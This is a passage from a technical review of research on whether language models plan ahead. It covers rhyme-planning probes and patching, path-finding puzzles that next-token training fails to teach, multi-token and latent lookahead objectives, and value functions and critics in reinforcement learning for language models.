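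In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the final rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break, in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line, so these models seemed to have formed a plan before starting the line.

Ma and Rui then used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended with "a sudden sense of fright" or "a sudden sense of fear". When they copied the hidden state at "fear" into the run with "fright", the model finished with "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the share of couplets that switched to the other prompt's rhyme when Ma and Rui copied the states from every layer at one position.

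| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the other 11 models exceeded 7% at the line break. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is far too large to be explained by the small number of prompts.

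Copying every layer's state at the last word affects everything that follows just as changing the word itself would. The high numbers in the middle column therefore show only that models look back at the word they have to rhyme with. The right-hand column is better evidence of preparation, and by that measure only Gemma-3-27B prepared a rhyme at the line break and then used it. Attention heads move information between positions, and Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five heads that copy information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break.

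Steering at the first line's last word worked in all the models that Maar and colleagues tested, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Many models may look up the first line's last word only when they need it. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads read the end of the first line throughout the second line, but mostly influenced words near the end of the second line. A late lookup can still shape the last few words before the rhyme, which may be why Maar and colleagues found some backward planning in every model.

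### How far ahead models look

Other studies have tried to measure how far ahead a model prepares, but the answer depends on what the model has to predict. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on several kinds of data. They compressed the models' hidden states into a limited set of codes and measured the mutual information between them, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. This measured how strongly the computation on a prompt was connected to the states from which the model later chose each token.

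On sentences from an artificial grammar, the connection fell to about a fifth of its initial strength within ten tokens. The connection lasted much longer when the model had to find a route through a network of numbered points. Each prompt listed the links between points in random order, and the answer was a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On paths of four points, the prompt's hidden states contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

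Each network also had two correct routes and a dead end. When the model gave one correct route, its hidden states contained 7.6 times as much information about the other correct route as about the dead end. On paths of six points this ratio was 1.45, and the model found a complete route 60% of the time, versus 92% on the shorter paths. The results suggest that training on prediction can produce lookahead when a task requires it, though it fails on some planning tasks. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't intervene on the hidden states, so they can't show that the model used this information to choose its route.

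Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* that models that write out their reasoning before answering plan only a short way ahead. They trained probes on Qwen3-32B and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model they had first trained with reinforcement learning on their 12 tasks. One task was to decide whether a particular digit occurred an even or odd number of times in a list. The table shows the probability the probes gave to the correct answer as the model worked through the list.

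| Model | Two digits left | One digit left | All digits counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model after reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

Guessing would give 0.5. The probes found no sign of the answer even with one digit left, when the model needed only its current count and a digit already in the prompt. A model that is about to write down the next step has little need to work it out early, so this result may reflect the use of written reasoning more than the limits of the network.

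On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few words of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues doubt that this reflects a plan, because on almost all tasks these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. They think the model has a rough estimate of the answer from the start. A probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent either, since it could be present in a form that the probe can't detect.

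Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that a model's planning horizon changes as it writes. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to produce 60 random guesses of people's heights, starting from 69 different values. Regressions on the hidden states predicted the next numbers well and later numbers much less well. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, or three numbers ahead, the fit improved over the course of the list. By the end, the hidden states accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's numbers and close to 100% in Qwen's.

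Yan and colleagues' explanation is that a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to the model, so it begins with a tentative plan and revises it. The plan settles as the model writes more of the text itself. A simpler explanation is that the lists became repetitive. The models always chose the most probable token, which often leads to repeating patterns, and a repeating list is as easy to predict as 0, 2, 4, 6. The regression at each place in the list also had only 69 examples for several thousand inputs, so a good fit is weak evidence of planning.

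The evidence for the longest lookahead comes from stories. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 stories from four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Another language model divided the stories into events, about 12 per story, and labeled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the wider world. Probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than guessing from how common each type was.

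Much of this information could come from the story so far, since a reader halfway through a romance can also guess that a relationship will change. To check this, Jung and colleagues trained similar predictors on numerical summaries of the text alone. The hidden states gave significantly better predictions than both main text summaries only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale where perfect prediction scores 1. The hidden states do contain information about events further ahead, but it may not reflect anything the model has computed beyond what the text suggests.

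Jung and colleagues also tried steering with a direction taken from the probe for changes in relationships. In OLMo, strong steering raised or lowered the share of these events as intended, but made the writing somewhat worse. A smaller trial with Gemma didn't give comparable control, even though event types were easiest to predict from Gemma's hidden states. The OLMo result doesn't quite show that the model had a plan, because the researchers applied the steering at every token, so it could have worked by making each new sentence more about relationships.

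These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Ma and Rui found that in ordinary text, probes for the exact token eight places ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency. The model could still encode roughly what kind of event comes next, or which sound a line has to end on. Models seem to prepare further ahead when something already in the text, such as a rhyme or the goal of a route, tightly constrains a later token. For open-ended text and reasoning, the evidence for detailed plans beyond the next few tokens or the next step is weak.

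### Which models learned from prediction alone

Only models without reinforcement learning can show directly what prediction teaches, and many of these studies used models that had gone through further training.

| Study | Models | Training | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-2 architecture, Pythia | Prediction only | Cut the gradient during training |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Small transformers | Prediction only | None |
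| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Base and instruction-tuned versions | Steering |
| Anthropic's rhyme study | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prediction, then further training including reinforcement learning | Suppressed and injected features |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, up to 14B | Instruction-tuned in the main experiments | Changed features |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3 | Base or instruction-tuned not specified | Patching and steering |
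| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-7B | Further training in both, with reinforcement learning on the tasks for the smaller | None |
| Yan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction-tuned | None |
| Jung and colleagues | Four models, 24B to 32B | Instruction-tuned | Steering |

The label "instruction-tuned" can mean that a model was fine-tuned on demonstrations alone, but developers often add reinforcement learning before they release a model under that name. Lookahead in such a model could therefore come from any stage of its training.

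Steering also changed the rhymes of the base models that Maar and colleagues tested, and steering at the line break worked in the base versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Together with the sine task, this is good evidence that a model can learn to carry information forward for later tokens without reinforcement learning. The instruction-tuned versions generally scored higher on measures of planning, but they also rhymed more reliably, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of training on demonstrations.

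Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a long internal horizon either. Xu and colleagues used it to train their smaller model on the tasks they tested, but found no sign of the digit-counting answer in its hidden states until the count was complete. Rewarding correct answers can train a model to write out useful steps without training it to predict their result in advance.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may weaken the pressure to plan, and that models trained on their own outputs may face more of it. Suppose a model does not plan for "accountant" and so gives "an" a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.9. Its loss on that token rises from about 0.1 to 1.6 nats, so prediction does penalise the failure. But teacher forcing then supplies the correct "an", and the model can still predict "accountant". When it generates its own text, it will probably write "a", and must then either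 make a grammatical mistake or use a different noun.

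## Planning tasks that next-token training fails to teach

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may weaken the pressure to plan. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a more extreme case, a puzzle that looks trivial but that models failed to learn from ordinary next-token training. Much later work on strengthening lookahead uses this puzzle as a test.

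### The path-finding task

In the puzzle, several paths lead away from one node of a network and never meet again. The prompt lists the links in random order, then names the start and a goal, which is the end of one of the paths. The model has to write out the path to the goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three paths:

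4 → 8 → 2 → 7

4 → 9 → 1 → 3

4 → 5 → 10 → 6

If the goal is 7, the answer is 4 8 2 7. Only the choice of 8 needs foresight, because 4 also links to 9 and 5. The easy method is to work backwards from 7, since only 2 leads to 7 and only 8 leads to 2. During training, though, teacher forcing gives the model the correct answer up to each token, which makes the other steps even easier.

| Answer supplied so far | Token to predict | Easiest way to find it |
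|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Copy the start from the prompt |
| 4 | 8 | Trace the path back from 7 |
| 4 8 | 2 | Find the link that starts at 8 |
| 4 8 2 | 7 | Find the link that starts at 2 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup in the last two rows the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. At the first choice, a model that has learned only this shortcut gives 8, 9 and 5 a probability of one third each, so its loss there is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. Its loss is close to zero everywhere else.

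The gradient from errors on the later tokens, 2 and 7, might have trained the model to trace the path before choosing 8. Once the shortcut removes those errors, almost none of that gradient is left.

The model must then learn to trace the path using only the training signal from the first choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this can require a search through exponentially many procedures. With ten possible operations at each step, a four-step trace would have 10,000 combinations. A combination with three correct operations would usually do no better than one with none, so the optimiser couldn't use the loss to move towards the correct combination.

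The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, on 200,000 puzzles until the models got every training example right. On new puzzles of the same size, the models chose the correct path about as often as random guessing would, which is one time in five when there are five paths. When given a random first node, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Training on reversed answers, such as 7 2 8 4, largely solved the problem, because each step is then a simple lookup.

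In the path-finding task, the model has to guess the first node even though the prefix is correct. If it guesses wrong, it follows the wrong path without making any further mistakes. This differs from the accumulation of errors during generation, where a model still predicts well after a correct prefix.

The objective rewards planning here, even with a horizon of one, because the prompt fully determines the 8 and a model must predict it to reach the lowest possible log loss. The model fails because training doesn't produce the computation needed to predict it.

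### Solving the task with next-token training

Later experiments support part of this explanation but show that the failure depends heavily on how the puzzle is set up. Frydenlund trained models to predict only the first node, which left no later tokens on which to learn the shortcut, and all of them still failed. The first step is therefore very hard to learn from a single token, even without direct interference from the shortcut.

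The random order of the links also matters. A language model can attend only to earlier tokens, so the model needs different rules depending on whether 8–2 comes before or after 2–7 in the prompt. When Frydenlund kept each path's links together and in order, and put the question before the list, all 11 training runs succeeded for each number of paths from two to five. That arrangement lets a model count back a fixed number of places from the goal. A later experiment removed this shortcut by mixing the paths together while keeping each path's links in order, and small models could still learn the task.

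That experiment comes from the most direct reply, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025). Standard models learned the original task, with links in any order, after fairly small changes to the training examples. One change let the question name any node on the path. If it names 2 instead of 7, the model only has to go back one link to find 8, and it can learn longer traces from there. Hiding some of the answer tokens or mixing paths of different lengths also worked. Frydenlund explains that each change breaks the task into easier parts, which helps even if the shortcut remains.

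These fixes show that next-token training can teach the task, but none worked reliably on larger graphs, so they don't provide a general method. Frydenlund also argues that the hard part is piecing together the graph, not planning. When models had to list each path's first node beside its last, they identified both sets of nodes but usually failed to match them, even though this required no choice between paths. This distinction seems less important here, because tracing a path to its end is the foresight that the first step requires.

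Models can also learn the task when the graph is stored in their parameters. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, used one fixed graph of up to 50,000 nodes. They trained models to recall individual links and, for three quarters of the paths, to name the first node on the way to the goal. The models named the first node on the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy, although they had not been trained on the later steps of any path. They had given nodes on the same path similar internal representations, so they could choose the neighbour of the start whose representation was most similar to the goal's. This weakens the argument from exponential search, at least for graphs that a model has memorised.

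Thankaraj and colleagues kept ordinary log loss but changed the training text. Their method, Trelawney, copies a later part of the answer to an earlier place, between special markers. In the example, the model would write 2 as a subgoal before writing 8, which splits the trace into two single steps. After training on a mix of altered and ordinary examples, models could improve even when they generated answers without subgoals. With 20 paths of five nodes, accuracy rose from 5% to 100%. With two paths of ten nodes, accuracy stayed at 50% without subgoals but reached 91% when the model wrote its own subgoal first.

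### Adding targets beyond the next token

Another approach leaves the text unchanged but trains the model to predict more than the next token. The table shows what each kind of training would require the model to predict in the example after it has received the 4 that starts the answer.

| Training target | What the model must predict |
|---|---|
| Next token | 8 |
| Next two tokens | 8, and 2 without being given the 8 |
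| Next token and a summary | 8, and that 2 and 7 come later in some order |
| Latent lookahead, three steps | 8, 2 and 7, before writing the 8 |

Multi-token prediction adds output layers, called heads, that predict tokens further ahead from the same prefix. The model can't use the shortcut to predict the 2 from a prefix that doesn't yet include the 8. It can instead find the 2 by going back one link from the goal, and then needs to go back only one more to find the 8. After training, developers can discard the extra heads and generate text one token at a time as usual.

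*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on graphs with two paths of five nodes. Next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy whatever the amount of data, while training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. The paper also analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a smaller graph, where the second token to predict is the goal itself. Training an extra head to predict that token makes the first layer attend to the goal, and the second layer then learns to find the node that leads there.

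Multi-token prediction can also help when the shortcut is unavailable. Huang and colleagues tested it on trees that branch at every node, so looking up the previous node is never enough to determine the next one. Next-token training improved with more data and larger models on these trees, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings.

Multi-token prediction needs an extra head for each additional token, and its benefits for general language tasks are less clear. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) reports that training 7-billion-parameter models to predict two tokens made no difference on a set of standard language benchmarks, and training them to predict four slightly lowered scores. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that the method barely extended the planning horizon of a small model trained on an artificial grammar.

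Future summary prediction covers a longer stretch of text with a single extra head. In the simpler version, the head predicts which tokens will appear in a later window, but not where. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version solved path-finding puzzles with paths of length 6 and 8. Multi-token prediction failed on the longer paths even with four extra heads.

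Much of a long window of ordinary text is unpredictable, so Mahajan and colleagues also trained a second language model that reads text from right to left. The extra head learns to predict that model's hidden state, which summarises the text ahead. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens scored 76.6% on a set of school science questions, compared with 71.8% for next-token training. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics was slightly lower, at 70.5% compared with 71.6%. Training the second model roughly doubles the total computation.

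Latent lookahead gives a model extra computation before it writes a token. In *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input for a fixed number of steps. Each of these hidden steps is trained to predict one of the coming tokens. The steps can all attend to one another, so a conclusion about a later token can change the prediction of an earlier one. In a Sudoku, for example, a cell might allow 1 or 3 until the model works out that a later cell in the same row must be 3.

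A two-layer transformer solved 35.5% of full-size Sudoku puzzles with latent lookahead and 12.5% with next-token training. The next-token model still solved 12.5% when it was given extra computation in the form of blank tokens, one for each hidden step in latent lookahead. Latent lookahead is slow because its hidden steps must run one after another in both training and use, and the Sudoku model took 70 of them. When Noci and colleagues added the method to pretrained language models, the results were mixed and roughly matched ordinary fine-tuning.

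### Lookahead without reward

Latent lookahead and Dreamer both run through imagined future steps, and both can use backpropagation through time because they don't sample tokens along the way. Dreamer adjusts its actions to raise a predicted reward, whereas latent lookahead adjusts its hidden steps to match the text that actually follows.

The other added targets also come from the text. These methods can strengthen lookahead considerably, but like next-token prediction, they pass only the first of the five tests for reinforcement learning.

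Reinforcement learning doesn't require lookahead in the trained system either. A thermostat policy trained with REINFORCE could be a table listing an action for each temperature, with no prediction of how warm the room will get. So we can't tell which kind of training produced a model from whether it plans ahead alone.

### The cost of anticipation

Extra targets can also make a model worse at predicting the next token. Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, measured this trade-off in models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict later tokens from each model's hidden states, and defined

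anticipation cost = increase in next-token loss / gain in accuracy on later tokens

with both changes measured against next-token training. Their own method, LightMTP, trains a small extra head to predict the hidden states that the model itself will compute a few tokens later. It adds at most 1% to the number of parameters and needs no second model.

The table compares the methods on ordinary text and on Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Perplexity per byte is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between for each byte of text, so lower is better. The Countdown scores for multi-token prediction and LightMTP are for versions that look four tokens ahead.

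| Training | Perplexity per byte | Countdown puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 1.683 | 46.4% |
| Multi-token prediction, simple heads | 1.698 | 55.8% |
| Multi-token prediction, DeepSeek's design | 1.762 | 55.4% |
| Future summary prediction | 1.685 | 34.9% |
| LightMTP, one target | 1.684 | 55.5% |

Both multi-token methods predicted ordinary text less well, even though Czinczoll and colleagues trained them on 14 to 21% more tokens to allow for their extra parameters. The low Countdown score for future summaries is less informative, because accuracy became unstable late in two of the three training runs.

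In this table, LightMTP seems to do little harm to next-token prediction. But when Czinczoll and colleagues added a term to its loss that pushed the hidden states at different positions apart, the states contained more information about later tokens and perplexity rose from 1.684 to 1.694. They conclude that, at this scale, encoding more about future tokens eventually worsens next-token prediction.

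This fits the idea that improving one prediction can worsen another when they share limited computation. An extra target can make a model store information about later tokens that isn't useful enough for next-token prediction to justify the space. But in puzzles like path-finding, the extra target can help because ordinary training may never find the right procedure.

A larger model may have more room for both, and future summary prediction performed better relative to the other methods at 8 billion parameters than at 3 billion. The best lookahead distance probably also depends on the text. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026) reports gains on planning tasks from training a model to predict its own later representations at several time scales. The method's designers still set the lookahead distance by hand, but suggest that future versions could choose it dynamically.

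## Value functions, learned explicitly and held implicitly

The extra targets that strengthen lookahead all come from the text. Many reinforcement learning systems also train a value function, whose targets come from rewards. Training a value function doesn't clearly separate reinforcement learning from next-token prediction, because some reinforcement learning methods don't train one and a predictor's probabilities can be read as values.

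### State values, action values and advantages

The state value V(s) is the average return from situation s onwards if the system follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return if the system takes action a in s and then follows the policy. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average.

Suppose a policy writes documents with the probabilities of the three-document language, and a checker gives a reward of 1 if the document ends in B. The value is 0.5 after a first A and 1 after a first B. The value of the empty document is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, so writing A first has an advantage of −0.2 and writing B first has an advantage of 0.3.

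That calculation is a case of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor (1 in this example) and s′ is the next state. A second version describes the best possible policy, and uses the value of the best next action instead of an average:

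Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · max Q*(s′, a′)

In the small language, Q* for a first A is 1 rather than 0.5, because the best policy would always write B next.

### A temporal-difference update

A learner that doesn't know the values can start with guesses and use the Bellman equation to correct them. After each step, temporal-difference learning compares the guess for the old state with the reward received plus the guess for the new state:

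δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The difference δ is the temporal-difference error, and α is a learning rate. Suppose the guesses are 0.5 for the empty document, 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B, and α is 0.1. The policy writes B and receives no reward. The error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the guess for the empty document rises by 0.1 × 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.54. Using one guess to correct another before the document is finished is called bootstrapping.

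The alternative is to wait for the final reward and move the guess towards that. In the example, the final reward is 0 or 1 and averages 0.7, the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.46. The bootstrapped target is 0.5 or 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.20, but it averages 0.66 because the guess after B is too low. Bootstrapping reduces noise but introduces errors that last until the later guesses improve.

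### What a critic does for a language model

A critic is a value function that helps train a policy. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes the typical critic for a language model as a copy of the model with an extra output that gives one number for each prefix. The critic generates no text. Its numbers serve as baselines and can also replace part of the observed reward.

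In the small language, the credit each token gets depends on the method. In this example, the policy has generated AB, which earns a reward of 1, and the critic's values are exact.

| Method | Credit for the first token, A | Credit for the second token, B |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, if the group averages 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Critic as baseline for the final reward | 0.3 | 0.5 |
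| Critic with one-step bootstrapping | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Only the last method penalises the first token, A, which lowered the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.5 before a lucky second token. Averaged over many documents, all four methods give the first token the same update, but with different amounts of noise. The update's standard deviation is 0.68 with a constant baseline of 0.7 and 0.20 with one-step bootstrapping. PPO can mix the methods in the last two rows through a setting called λ, where 1 gives the third row and 0 gives the fourth.

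GRPO, a widely used method, doesn't train a critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from the reward of each. (The original version also rescales the result.) The average estimates the value of a single state, the prompt, but GRPO computes it afresh each time rather than training a network to predict it. The simplest form of REINFORCE doesn't estimate values at all.

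Training a critic takes extra resources, and its estimates can be inaccurate, which are both reasons to do without one. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* that training with a critic as large as the policy takes roughly twice the resources of training without one. According to Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, a critic has to work out both what counts as success and what the policy is likely to write next. The training labels give it little help, because every prefix of a response is labelled with the same final reward, whether the latest step was progress or a mistake.

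Critics have become more attractive now that researchers give them information the policy lacks. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Sudoku and gave the critic the solved grid. In all four of their experiments, critics with extra information led to higher rewards than ordinary critics, and the gain was largest on Sudoku. Manvi and colleagues give the critic other attempts at the same problem, along with the rewards those attempts received.

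The extra information must not depend on the token that the critic is evaluating. If the critic is given the reward of the attempt itself, it can repeat that number at every token, which makes every token's advantage zero. When Manvi and colleagues tried this, the critic's training loss fell to zero, but its token-by-token estimates on new problems did not correlate with those of their working critic.

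Their critic also shows how similar the two kinds of training can be. It reuses a few of the language model's token scores instead of adding a separate value output, and it is trained with log loss to predict whether the attempt will succeed. This has the same form as next-token prediction, except that the labels come from a reward.

### Value functions as a test of reinforcement learning

Defining reinforcement learning by a learned value function would exclude GRPO and REINFORCE, even when they train a model on its own answers and so pass all five tests. It could also include systems that learn values but never act on them. For example, a network could learn to predict the winner from any chess position through supervised learning on recorded games, without ever choosing a move.

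In *The LLM Already Knows*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly used temporal-difference learning to train a small network that reads a language model's hidden states and predicts the quality of its answer. This training didn't change the language model, so none of its answers became more likely.

Bootstrapping doesn't reliably identify reinforcement learning either. Venkatraman and colleagues set λ to 1, so their critics learned from final rewards alone, without bootstrapping. Temporal-difference learning uses bootstrapping but can estimate quantities unrelated to reward, such as how often each state will come up later. A value function is therefore a common tool of reinforcement learning but not part of its definition.

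### Soft values in next-token probabilities

Next-token training has no value target, and its loss contains no estimate of later losses. *Q-SFT* (2024) calls value learning "very different from traditional next-token prediction" and says fine-tuning a language model for it requires changes such as an added value output. LightMTP is a little closer to bootstrapping because its extra head learns to predict something the model will compute later, but this prediction isn't an estimate of reward.

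A predictor's probabilities still imply values. Given any rule for rewarding finished documents, you could multiply each possible continuation's reward by its probability and add up the results, as in the calculation of 0.7. The model need not have done this sum, which would have about 10⁴⁵⁰ terms for continuations of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000.

There is a more direct connection, through a variant called entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. It adds a bonus for entropy, or unpredictability, to the reward, so the best policy keeps several options open. With the bonus at full weight and no discounting, the Bellman equation becomes

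Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

and the best policy is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which is the softmax of the action values. These are called soft values because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum.

Now let the reward for a finished document be the logarithm of its probability in the small language, given at the last token. The reward is ln 0.3 for AA and AB, ln 0.4 for BB, and minus infinity for BA, which never occurs. The soft value after A is ln(0.3 + 0.3) = ln 0.6, and after B it is ln 0.4. The softmax of these values gives 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which are the language's probabilities for the first token.

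| First token | Average later reward | Entropy bonus | Soft value | Value without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.20 | 0.69 | −0.51 | −1.20 |
| B | −0.92 | 0 | −0.92 | −0.92 |

The last column shows the agent with a horizon of two, which always writes BB. The bonus reverses the order of A and B because A leaves two equally good endings and B only one. It also makes the agent match a distribution instead of always writing the highest-scoring sequence.

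An energy-based model gives each complete sequence a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves that every such model corresponds to exactly one set of next-token scores, and vice versa, if both kinds of score can take any value. The next-token score is the immediate reward plus the soft value of the prefix with that token added. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the same link in reinforcement learning terms, where the best policy at each state is an energy-based model built from the action values.

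Subtracting the soft value of the next prefix from each next-token score converts the scores to rewards, but converting rewards to scores is harder because it requires a sum over all possible continuations. Training on text avoids that sum, because the model with the lowest possible log loss already has the right soft values. Blondel and colleagues trained energy-based and next-token models tiny enough for everything to be computed exactly, and both kinds reached the same loss. Converting the energy-based model's scores gave approximately the next-token model's scores.

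So a perfect next-token predictor looks ahead in a precise sense. In the path-finding puzzle with goal 7 and a choice between 8, 9 and 5, the soft value is 0 after 8 and minus infinity after the other two, because only 8 leads to the goal. A model that gives each node a probability of one third hasn't learned these values. Blondel and colleagues attribute such failures to the difficulty of reaching the minimum of the loss, which is consistent with the experiments in which small changes to the data made the puzzle learnable.

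The proof doesn't establish how hard the values are to learn. Blondel and colleagues point out that each score has to combine a local judgement with a summary of every possible future, while the network has access only to earlier tokens. They also show that the KL divergence between the two models is at most 2T times the largest error in any score, where T is the maximum length. With 100 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, the bound is 2 nats, so small errors can add up over a long text.

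### A reward defined by the data

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) state a related result more boldly in *From r to Q*: a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. They use this to explain how a method for learning from people's preferences can assign credit to individual tokens. But even an untrained network with random parameters is optimal for some equally random reward. The result holds for any model that ends in a softmax, so it can't show that training was reinforcement learning.

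The reward isn't unique either. In the small language, the reward could arrive token by token instead of at the end, with ln 0.6 for a first A and then ln 0.5 for either second token. The total for each document and the best policy stay the same, but the soft value after A is now ln(0.5 + 0.5) = 0, as it is after B. The policy chooses A for later reward under the first description and only for immediate reward under the second. Rafailov and colleagues draw on an older theorem that covers all such changes. We therefore can't tell from the probabilities alone whether a predictor has a horizon of one token or of a whole document.

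The larger limitation is the source of the reward. Blondel and colleagues compare learning it from text to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would make observed behaviour optimal. Here the inferred reward for a document is just the logarithm of how common it is, so a common spelling mistake gets a higher reward than a rare correct sentence.

A reinforcement learner's goal can be set independently of the text. If the checker started to reward documents that end in A, the learner's values would change even though the language stayed the same, whereas a predictor's soft values would change only if the text did. The soft-value reading explains well why accurate prediction requires lookahead, but it gives no reason to attribute any goal to a predictor, even figuratively, beyond resembling its data.

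### Signs of expected success inside models

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the chance that a model will answer correctly is a value in the ordinary sense. Several studies have found information about this chance in hidden states, often before the model writes anything. They report AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing.

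Zhu and colleagues counted a question as easy if a model answered it correctly in all three attempts. Their probe used the question alone to separate easy from hard science questions, with an AUC of 0.93 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and 0.92 for InternVL3-8B.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for where this information is located. They trained a probe with temporal-difference learning, then removed the inputs it relied on least. The probe stayed accurate when it used less than 1% of the numbers in a hidden state, and they call these value neurons. A second set, which they call dopamine neurons, tracked temporal-difference errors, rising when a solution made unexpected progress and falling when it went wrong.

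Before the models began to answer, though, the value neurons gave a modest signal, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better than the value neurons on both sets. At the end of the answer, the value neurons' AUC was mostly above 0.8.

Xu and colleagues also set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time and measured accuracy on mathematics problems.

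| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy over four layers |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random 1% | 74.6% |
| Top 1% from a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
| Top 1% by Wanda, a measure of importance | 65.8% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |

In one of those layers, the same treatment barely affected two tests of factual recall, with one score rising by 3.6 points and the other falling by 3.0. This shows that the model needs these neurons for mathematics, but not that it uses them to estimate success. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, which could matter for other reasons. They also acknowledge that their theoretical motivation is loose. It starts from the soft-value formula, but a text predictor's soft values measure how common a continuation is, not whether it is correct.

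Choi and colleagues use such information in training. Their method, POISE, replaces the critic with a linear regression on the policy's hidden states and its uncertainty about each token. A baseline must not depend on the response it is used to evaluate, so POISE samples two responses to each prompt and computes the baseline for each from the hidden states of the other. The regression was competitive with a separate critic as large as the policy, and often more accurate, though its input included a response as well as the prompt, while the critic's input was only the prompt. With equal computing power, POISE outperformed DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, on a mix of six kinds of task.

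A policy's hidden states can therefore hold much of what a critic would have to learn. But Choi and colleagues had to train the regression on observed rewards to make that information usable, and the training procedure, not the policy, then used it.

### Temporal-difference signals without reward training

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) bears more directly on what prediction can teach. In the study, Meta's Llama 3 70B played a small game described in its prompt. The model first chose left or right, which led to an apple or an orange but earned no points. It then chose left or right again and received points. Its parameters stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the record of earlier rounds in the prompt.

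After seven rounds of random moves, Llama scored above chance and often found the best strategy, but a version with 8 billion parameters did not. Q-learning, which applies the temporal-difference update to action values, fit Llama's choices better than a variant that counted only immediate rewards.

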